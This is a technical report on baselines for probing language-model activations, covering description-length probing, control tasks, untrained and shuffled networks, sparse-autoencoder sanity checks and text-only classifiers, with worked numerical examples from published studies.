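Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, and 6.6 bits when the probe is confidently wrong and p is 0.01.

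Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so online coding builds one along the way. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels with no model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels are through. The description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their activations)

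where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Here is an invented example with 400 yes-or-no labels:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Cost, real task | Cost, control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | nothing | 50 × 1.0 = 50 bits | 50 × 1.0 = 50 bits |
| 51–100 | 50 labels | 50 × 0.6 = 30 bits | 50 × 1.0 = 50 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 100 × 0.4 = 40 bits | 100 × 0.8 = 80 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 200 × 0.3 = 60 bits | 200 × 0.5 = 100 bits |
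| Total | | 180 bits | 280 bits |

With enough data, the two probes might reach the same accuracy, but the control labels take longer to learn and take 100 more bits to send. Sending everything without a probe would take 400 bits.

This measure is useful when there are few examples and many dimensions because chance fits make the code longer. Each probe encodes a block it was not trained on. If the labels are coin tosses, each label takes at least 1 bit on average, whatever the probe predicts, so the total averages at least 400 bits. An overfitted probe makes confident mistakes, which raise the total further. Related examples in different blocks can still shorten the code for the wrong reasons.

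Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before they include any context. Without a probe, encoding the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
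| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word vector is enough to look up a random tag but not to tell whether "saw" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The description length is still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the layer-0 comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

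They also tried a different code, which includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes units that add more to the length than they save. On layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for the control task kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe of suitable size, whereas here training determines the size.

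The real tags take the fewest bits to send from layer 1, at 96 kilobits against 115 from layer 2, whereas selectivity favoured layer 2. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts accuracy on the control task. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength also puts layer 2 ahead, by 602 kilobits to 419, mainly because random tags take so many bits to learn from it. A layer's selectivity is therefore higher when words are harder to identify from it. That is useful for deciding whether a probe relied on word identity, but it is a doubtful reason to say that the layer represents grammar better.

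Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger tagging dataset, Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first layer with a version whose weights above the word vectors were random. Accuracy was 97.8% for the trained layer and 95.7% for the random one, and description length was 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, which would be less than one statement in a set of 354 Spanish statements. A study this small needs larger early blocks. It should also average over several random orders, because the total will depend on which statements come first.

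### Word-level control tasks since 2023

Researchers still use control tasks for their original purpose. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), Starace, Papakostas and colleagues trained an MLP probe on activations from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The probe tagged words with 96% accuracy and scored 63% on the control task, for a selectivity of 33 points. This is far above the 4.5 that Hewitt and Liang got from their MLP. One possible reason is that Starace and colleagues stopped training the control probe after the number of steps the real probe had needed, and memorising may take longer. The model and the corpus also differ. Selectivity figures are hard to interpret without the training details of both probes.

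Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tags in six languages and applied it to seven models. Selectivity was positive at every layer for all languages except Igbo. It was low in the early layers and highest in the later ones, which fits the idea that early layers mostly reflect word identity.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) contains two cases where selectivity is hard to interpret. The researchers probed two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 points during training.

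- For the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, selectivity was negative at every point. These properties depend on the rest of the sentence, while a random tag depends only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations. The negative values show that the control was the easier task. They do not show that the model lacks the property.
- For statistics of word sequences, such as how likely one token is to follow another, no sequence type appeared in both the training and the test data. The control probe had nothing to look up, and its R² on new data was below 0. Subtracting a negative number made selectivity higher than the real score.

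Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using selectivity only to find when a property becomes easier to decode. The control scores barely change during training, so the selectivity curve often has the same shape as the raw score curve. Both cases would be misleading for a claim about how much a model represents.

### When the label belongs to a whole sentence

For the Spanish statements, the team has one label per sentence. Aduah and Meyer conclude that control tasks do not apply at the sentence level, and compare their news-topic probes with an untrained network instead. Barez and colleagues keep the name but change the procedure, defining a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If every input occurs once, giving each a fixed random label is the same as shuffling the labels, and the probe cannot memorise anything that would help on the test set.

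*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task for thirteen models and got an average accuracy of 0.332, about what chance predicts, against 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D, and reports selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another. It attributes any above-chance control score to the probe's capacity, but a probe of any size averages 25% on held-out questions labelled this way. Selectivity here is therefore accuracy minus chance, plus noise, and doesn't show whether the probe is too powerful.

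*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) also uses shuffled labels, but divides the difference between the probe's accuracy and the control accuracy by the control accuracy, and treats values above 0.5 as high. The result therefore depends on the number of classes. A probe needs 75% accuracy to reach 0.5 with two balanced classes, but only 15% with ten.

A control can also reveal a flaw in the scoring. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counts a task as decodable only if the real probe beats its control. On a task about the colours of objects, the real probe for one Llama model had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the control probe. The real probe failed to beat its control in all six models. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can score well by always listing them all. The control prevented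 a false claim of success, but the result does not show that the activations lack information about colour. The share of correct first guesses would be a better test of that.

Applying Hewitt and Liang's idea to sentences requires something that recurs in the training and test data and that a probe could memorise. For statements placing cities in countries, this might be the country. Each country would be assigned a random label, shared by every statement about it, and a high score on these control labels would show that the probe can identify the country. But memorising countries could not explain a high score on the real labels if half the statements about each country are true. A simple check is to predict each test statement's label using the most common real label for its country in the training data.

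Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built controls of this kind based on position. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A probe then predicted which activations would lead to the correct answer. Activations from early positions do so more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position.

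One of their controls gives every position a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for word types. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the control with random labels and 0.552 for the one with shuffled labels. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

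The shuffled control is the more informative one because it measures how much position helps on the real labels. Neither control accounts for differences between questions. Some questions probably have many more successful activations than others, and a probe that recognised easy questions could reach an AUROC above 0.5 without distinguishing between activations from the same question. Mehrafarin and Konstas could test for this by computing the AUROC within each question.

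## What does a probe find in a network that was never trained?

To build an untrained-network baseline, researchers randomise some or all of a network's weights, run the same texts through it, and fit the same probe to the same labels. A control task instead keeps the network and replaces the labels. A probe on an untrained network often does much better than guessing, even though the network has learned no grammar or geography, and on some tasks it even beats the same probe on the trained network.

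### Why random networks support probes

A language model starts by looking up a vector, or embedding, for each token. In an untrained model the embeddings are random, but a token has the same one every time it occurs. A probe can therefore learn that one random vector usually goes with the tag "verb" and another with "noun". Zhang and Bowman fitted a probe to random word vectors and got 90.2% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 89.9% for giving each word its most common tag.

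The embedding also survives the trip through the layers. Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the activation after L layers is

h = e + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_L

where e is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the layers. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. With d = 4,096, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64. Even if random layers add a vector ten times as long as the embedding, it typically shifts the activation along any given direction by only 10/64, or 16%, of the embedding's length. A probe can still read the embedding through that much noise.

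Random transformer layers also move information between tokens through attention, which gives each token a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. Without training, the weights are arbitrary, but the average still contains the other tokens' embeddings, passed through a random matrix. The vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence therefore contains a mixture of the embeddings of the words before it, and a probe can use that mixture much as it would use word counts.

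For some labels, a probe can do nearly as well on the input embeddings as on the last layer's activations. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a text of a few sentences involves ambition. A probe on the average of Llama-3-8B's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 87% accuracy. These embeddings came from a trained model, so this is not an untrained baseline, but it shows that the label needs little computation. A probe on the last token's embedding alone did about as well as guessing, but it scored 81% after one layer of the trained model and 92% after the last layer.

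Random layers can also create features that were not linearly readable before. As the last section showed, a linear probe cannot detect whether two numbers a and b, each +1 or −1, are equal until a layer adds their product as a feature. Two neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative (ReLU neurons) work just as well, if one computes ReLU(a + b) and the other ReLU(−a − b). Their sum is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe can read the label. These two neurons don't have to be trained, because a layer with many random neurons will contain some that are close enough.

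*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves that one random ReLU layer, if wide enough, will with high probability transform two classes so that a hyperplane can separate them. The proof assumes that every point in one class is at least some distance δ from every point in the other.

In the proof, each neuron defines a random hyperplane. It outputs a point's distance from the hyperplane if the point is on one side and zero if it is on the other. The points are ordered from the farthest from the centre to the nearest. With enough neurons, each point has one that is active on it but outputs zero on every later point of the opposite class. The separating weights can then be set one at a time, starting from the innermost point, with each weight large enough to outweigh those already set.

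The theorem requires an enormous width. For 354 points in only 10 dimensions, all within a distance R of the centre and with opposite classes at least R apart, the paper's first bound is about 700 billion neurons for a 95% guarantee. A second bound depends on how spread out the data are rather than on the number of dimensions, but it also grows very fast. The theorem explains why random layers can help a linear probe, but it can't be used to predict how much a real layer will help.

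The theorem goes further than Cover's count of the labellings that a probe can fit, because it covers whole regions of the input space. If two classes occupy separate regions, the same hyperplane will also sort new points from those regions. The probe still has to find that hyperplane from a limited number of labels, and early experiments suggest that untrained networks fall short at this step.

### Early results with untrained networks

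Zhang and Bowman used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained some on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, and left others untrained. They then fitted probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

The table compares the untrained networks with a language model trained on 63 million sentences, using the best layer of each. The last column shows the result of giving each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data.

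| Task | Share of labels used | Untrained | Trained | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 79.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| Supertag | 100% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Supertag | 10% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 68.3% |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.0% | 83.9% | 62.3% |

With all the labels, training the network adds only three points on parts of speech and eight on supertags. With 1% of the labels, a few hundred sentences, training adds 15 and 22 points, and the untrained network does worse than the table of common tags. Researchers could therefore conclude that training hardly matters if they used only the full dataset, or that untrained networks contain little of use if they used only a small sample. The baseline has to use the same number of labels as the real probe.

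Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on untrained networks were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word, out of about 1,000 candidates, using the activation at another position. Probes on the untrained networks did this better than probes on any trained one. Training therefore seems to discard some information about the exact words while making grammar easier for probes to read.

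In most of their trained networks, parts of speech were easier to read from the first LSTM layer than from the second. The untrained networks had the same pattern, with 93.7% on the first layer and 90.5% on the second, so the architecture alone can produce it. A difference between layers is therefore not enough to show how a trained model organises grammar.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, ran a similar comparison on whole sentences, with 100,000 training sentences for each of ten tasks. Their untrained networks received trained word vectors, so only the part that combines words into a sentence was random. The table shows five of the tasks for an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value in each dimension.

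| Task | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Order of the main phrases (20 classes) | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| Have two clauses swapped places? | 54.8% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Has one word been replaced? | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

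Training improves probe scores on phrase order and swapped clauses. For tense, the average of the word vectors already does as well as either network, because the verbs in a sentence usually share a tense. When the probe has to name the word, the trained network scores 30 points lower than the untrained one. A score below the untrained baseline therefore doesn't indicate a poor model. Training may have removed information that the network's task didn't require.

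The strangest result is in the last row, where an average of word vectors barely beats guessing, an untrained LSTM gets 73%, and training adds nothing. Conneau and colleagues attribute the score to something in the architecture, since knowing word positions should not reveal which sentences have an out-of-place word. A variant of the untrained LSTM that keeps only its final state scored 51%, so the way the network combines its states makes a 22-point difference without any training. The untrained LSTM also labelled 83% of the sentences as altered, when only about half were, while people tended to make the opposite mistake. Comparing the trained network only with the 50% expected from guessing would wrongly attribute its advantage to training.

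### What each form of randomisation tests

"Untrained" has several meanings, even among the studies above. Zhang and Bowman randomised everything, while Conneau and colleagues kept the word vectors, so their baselines contain different information.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score on the trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and a fixed vector for each token | Training made the label easier to read |
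| Layers random, embeddings kept | Everything the embeddings learned | The trained layers do something useful with the embeddings |
| Weights shuffled within each matrix | The architecture and the typical size of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters, and not only their size |
| An earlier checkpoint | Everything the model had learned by then | The label became easier to read later in training |

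The size of the weights determines how much each layer adds to the embedding. If random layers add little, a probe at layer 20 reads something close to the raw embedding, but if they add a lot, the embedding may be hard to find. Training often changes the size of the weights considerably, so a freshly initialised network often differs from the trained one in this respect too. Shuffling the trained weights, or drawing random ones with the same mean and variance, removes that difference.

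An earlier checkpoint is a stricter baseline than an untrained network, because even a briefly trained model has learned which words are common and which tend to appear together. Conneau and colleagues ran their probes after each pass through the training data. For networks trained to translate, most of the probe scores levelled off early while the translations kept improving, so those probes did not detect what the networks learned later.

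*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a cheap null. For the usual linear probe this null cannot work. If Q is a rotation, it turns each activation h into Qh. A probe with weights w then has an exact counterpart with weights Qw, because

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h and ‖Qw‖ = ‖w‖

If every activation is rotated in the same way and a linear probe's weights are rotated with them, the probe's score on each example and its penalty on squared weights stay the same. The best probe after the rotation therefore makes the same predictions as the best one before it, on both training and test data. In a test with 100 random rotations, all 100 null scores would tie with the real one, and the p-value would be 1 however good the probe was.

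Rotating the activations helps test claims about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons together. If a single neuron predicts sentiment well and no single coordinate does so after a rotation, the neuron is special in a way that a probe on the whole activation could not reveal. Rotation also changes the results of probes that use only a few coordinates, and of probes on inputs standardised column by column.

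### The dead salmon experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains the most direct recent tests of probes against random networks. In one, a probe on BERT with random weights predicts the sentiment of 300 film reviews better than guessing under cross-validation. This is possible without training the network because a review's average activation is roughly a random projection of its word counts, and words like "awful" predict sentiment.

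The paper then turns this into a formal test by fitting the same probe to the trained network and to 100 random ones, and computing a p-value from the rank of the trained network's score, as in a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that training made the relation between activations and labels no stronger than in a typical random network, whereas the null hypothesis when shuffling labels is that the two are unrelated.

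The first experiment probed for sentiment in 1,000 film reviews, using the average activation of each review, and compared BERT with 100 versions whose weights had all been reinitialised. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. The later layers showed a clear upward trend, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks at the usual 5% threshold. At each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one.

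This result is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The model's activations have 768 dimensions, and each probe was trained on 900 reviews, few enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels. These chance fits add noise to both networks' scores and could hide a real difference between them. More reviews or a stronger regularization penalty might change the outcome. The result does show that a probe with this design cannot support a claim about what BERT learned, however far above 50% it scores.

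The second experiment labelled each token in 500 sentences with its part of speech. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only these layers beat the random networks. According to the paper, this does not mean that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is available from the tokens and passes through random layers intact, so the trained model's margin over the random networks is more useful than its accuracy alone.

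The third experiment tested a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The claim is based on the finding that a linear probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. The experiment used Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them.

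The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones in the early layers, and by the final layers their advantage was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores.

That figure is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Networks that share the same trained embeddings will give similar scores, so the standard deviation is small, and even a modest gain in R² can be many times the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.005, for example, a gain of 0.125 would produce the same figure.

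Comparing trained layers with random ones also favors the trained layers. Random layers degrade the embeddings they receive, so a trained layer could beat their score of 0.38 just by preserving the embeddings. The trained layers have to score above 0.45, which the embeddings reached alone, to show that they added geographical information that a linear probe can use.

### Is an untrained baseline too strict?

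One objection to keeping the embeddings is that the model learned them too. The spellings of "Lyon" and "Marseille" don't show that the cities are close together, so if their embeddings are similar in a way that reflects geography, the model must have learned this from text during training. Including the embeddings in the baseline treats that learned information as part of the input.

The objection is right if the claim is that the model stores information about where places are, because the embeddings are part of the model and a fair baseline randomises them too. It is less convincing if the claim is that the model computes locations as it processes a sentence. The trained embeddings alone could then explain the probe's score, so the baseline should include them.

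A probe on a fully random network would still have some success with place names, because names with shared pieces, such as "San" or "ville", cluster in certain regions. The gap between that score and the 0.45 for random layers with trained embeddings would measure what the embeddings learned, and anything the fully trained network scored above 0.45 would come from its trained layers. The published experiment on places doesn't report a score for a fully random network, so we can't tell how much of the 0.45 came from training.

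The Spanish statements from earlier sections show how this could affect a truth probe. In a fully random network, the vectors for "gato" and "cat" are unrelated. A probe could still learn that certain words occur mostly in true statements, but it could not tell whether a new pair of words was a correct translation. With trained embeddings and random layers, the two vectors may be similar because the words occur in similar contexts. A random layer could make that similarity readable by a linear probe, much as the two neurons above did with equal numbers. The probe might then recognise some correct translations in a network whose layers were never trained.

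An untrained baseline is most informative when the label depends on how words relate to one another and can't be predicted from the words alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests trying such a task as a contrast to parts of speech. An experiment from two years earlier comes close to that test.

### XORs of arbitrary features

The below-50% scores that Marks reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* came from an experiment meant to disprove a suggestion by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Shah had suggested that if a language model linearly represents two features, it may well represent their XOR too (which is true when exactly one of the two is true), even when the model has no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was very unlikely.

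Marks took the statements about cities and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave three features for each statement: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. The XOR of the first two is true of "Alice" statements without "not" and "Bob" statements with it, and it's hard to see why a model would need this property.

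Linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B nevertheless predicted this XOR almost perfectly from the final full stop. Probes for other combinations did equally well, including the XOR of whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it ended in "banana" or "shed". Marks concluded that Shah was right.

One possible explanation was that any large network mixes its inputs in so many ways that almost every combination becomes readable by accident. This is why Marks also probed the scrambled LLaMA-2-13B, which has the same weights shuffled within each parameter matrix:

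- Probes could still tell "Alice" from "Bob" and detect "not". Both depend on single tokens, and a shuffled network still gives each token a fixed vector.
- The probe for the XOR did no better than 75%. A linear probe gets 75% just by predicting "starts with Alice or contains not", which gives the right answer in three of the four combinations.
- The truth of the statement was not linearly readable.

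If these results hold, the architecture alone is not enough for a probe to find either the XOR or the truth of a statement. The result for truth matters more for this report because it supports the view that truth probes on these city statements depend on something the model learned. It also fits Garg's finding that a classifier given the wording of these statements does no better than guessing.

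Marks used only one shuffled network, so we do not know how much the result varies between shuffles. The probes also had more inputs (5,120) than training statements (2,400), so they could fit any training labels. Zhang and Bowman found that untrained networks do especially badly when labels are scarce, so the XOR may have been present in the shuffled network but too weak to find with so few examples.

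A small simulation in the comments suggests that whether a linear probe can read the XOR of two features depends on how strongly the network represents them. The commenter sent lists of +1s and −1s through ten random layers with skip connections. The probe could read the XOR when each feature appeared many times in the input, but not when each appeared only once. Real models often represent a feature in several redundant ways, though perhaps not to that extent.

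Others had trouble reproducing the original effect. One commenter added the same two names to Amazon reviews and probed a different model. Probes for the name and the sentiment each scored above 90%, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. These results, which the commenter described as preliminary, suggest that not every pair of features has a readable XOR, even in a trained model.

The question matters because a direction that encodes an XOR could make a probe fail on new data. Suppose a team trains a truth probe only on statements without "not". On those statements, "true" and "true XOR contains not" are the same label, so the training data doesn't distinguish the two directions. If both are equally strong, the probe will use them equally. On statements with "not", the second signal reverses while the first stays the same, so they cancel and the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

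In practice the XOR direction seems to be weaker. In Marks's data, "Alice" and "not" each lined up with one of the three directions in which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onward. Suppose the XOR signal is half as strong as the truth signal, and the probe weights each signal in proportion to its strength. The two signals contribute 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 to the probe's score on the original statements and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on the negated ones. The margin shrinks by 40%, but the probe still gives the right answer unless noise overwhelms it. This fits Marks's finding that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, while one trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones.

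### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its latents make sense to a reader. One latent might respond to legal terms and another to DNA sequences. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether the standard automated version of this judgement distinguishes a trained model from a random one (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

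Researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised copies of each. Some copies kept the trained embeddings. Some had random weights matched in size to the trained ones, and others were the models before training. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the latent most. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the latent.

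The scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model, but the random networks scored lower on the smallest models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. The score can therefore separate trained from random networks in some settings, but a high score alone does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random numbers every time the token occurred, so that "cat" had a different vector at each appearance. Scores fell almost to chance. Random networks evidently score well because each token keeps the same vector wherever it occurs. An SAE can then devote a latent to a single token, and "fires on the word cat" describes such a latent very well.

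Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The interpretability score did not measure this difference between trained and random models. A latent that responds to the same idea in different words is much better evidence of learning than a high interpretability score alone.

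In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language models trained but made parts of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction. In one baseline they fixed the encoder at random values, and in another they fixed the decoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the decoder but required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

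On the main comparisons, the partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

- Interpretability was 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.
- Sparse probing, which tests how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, gave 0.69 against 0.72.
- Causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone, gave 0.73 against 0.72.

The closest matches came mostly from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are not entirely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The main model, Gemma-2-2B, has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent's cosine with a learned feature can therefore be about 30 times that of a typical random direction,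 and its encoder still learns as usual.

The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures, which suggests that training the SAE does help. They explained about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE and 79% for a soft-frozen one. They scored roughly 0.6 on causal editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

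Sparse probing is the exception. At one setting, an SAE with entirely random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, and an SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. The activations also came from a trained model, so if sentiment accounts for much of their variation, many arbitrary directions will partly capture it, and the search will find a good one. A high score is evidence that the activations contain sentiment, but only weak evidence that the SAE found how the model represents it.

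Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They also tested whether SAEs recover known features, using artificial 100-dimensional vectors built from 3,200 features, some common and some rare. All four types of SAE they trained accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors. One type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

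## Could the probe be reading the text instead of the model?

A text-only baseline is the best classifier someone can build for the probe's labels without using the network, working only from the input text or from features such as its length. Probing studies need one because the two classes in a dataset usually differ in more than the property of interest. The texts in one class may be longer, come from a later date or cover other topics. Activations preserve these differences, so a probe can use them, and its score won't drop on new samples collected in the same way.

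A probe can detect properties of the text instead of the model even when the label describes the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studied methods that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Llama-3-8B got most questions right in some subjects and few in others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the subject.

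### What shuffling the labels misses

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model recognises texts from its training data. They take 100 news snippets from 2016 that the model saw in training and 100 from 2023 that it did not. Eighty of the newer snippets mention a year after 2019, and none of the older ones do.

| | Mentions a year after 2019 | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, real labels | 0 | 100 |
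| Unseen, real labels | 80 | 20 |
| Seen, typical shuffle | 40 | 60 |
| Unseen, typical shuffle | 40 | 60 |

A probe that reads only the year gets 180 of the 200 right, or 90%. With shuffled labels, accuracy falls to about 50%, so the probe easily passes a permutation test. But shuffling breaks the link between label and year along with any link between label and memory, so the test doesn't show which one the probe used.

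Shuffling labels separately among snippets that mention a recent year and among those that don't would control for the date. But all 80 snippets with a recent year are unseen, so shuffling their labels changes nothing. Only the other 120 snippets, of which 20 are unseen, can provide evidence of anything beyond the date.

### Baselines from weak to strong

| Baseline | What it can use | What it misses |
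|---|---|---|
| Length and counts | Number of words, digits, commas or capital letters | The words themselves |
| n-grams | Which words, short phrases or runs of characters occur | The same meaning in different words |
| Average of the embedding layer | The probed model's learned vector for each token | Word order and context |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | Whatever a different trained network computes from the text | Anything only the probed model computes |

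Text length alone can predict a target better than a probe does. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) used probes on sentence embeddings to predict how many propositions a text contains. The number of tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of propositions, higher than the correlations for two of the three probes.

Word counts can also come close to a probe's accuracy on more consequential tasks. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was more than 95% accurate on most of those datasets.

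Word counts predict other labels less well than activations do. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 for sentiment, compared with 0.97 for a method using activations. Word counts do badly on phrases like "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-count classifier did significantly worse than its probe on new datasets. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for different kinds of reasoning step. Its probes beat the text classifiers overall in all three models, but the text classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases for them.

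A weak baseline makes a probe look better than it is. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether activations show what a request requires before the model starts to answer. They asked three yes-or-no questions about each request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right, so guessing scores 12.5%. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% on 920 test requests. That is

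- 81.5 points above guessing,
- 10.8 points above word counts,
- 9.9 points above sentence embeddings from E5, an older and much smaller model,
- 8.0 points above word and character n-grams.

The probe's margin over guessing is about ten times its margin over the best text classifier. The n-grams also beat the sentence embeddings here, so a team has to try several baselines to find the strongest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats the strongest baseline. But the comparison uses the probe's best layer, so some of the margin may come from the search over layers.

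The number of labels also affects how well a text-only baseline performs. For toxicity, the word-count classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A word-count classifier has to learn from the labels that two insults are alike, whereas a language model has already learned this from its training text. With few labels, this earlier learning may be the only reason a probe outperforms the word-count classifier.

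### Requests with misleading wording

Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. One gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title suggests a live inventory search, but the answer is in the request.

On the question that each request was meant to confuse, the Llama probes were right 79.1% of the time and the three text baselines 61.8% to 62.3%. The probes got 37 more requests right than the best baseline, a gap of about four standard errors if we treat the requests as independent. On all three questions together, the probes scored 60.5% and the baselines 35.9% to 38.6%. Probes on three other models gave similar results.

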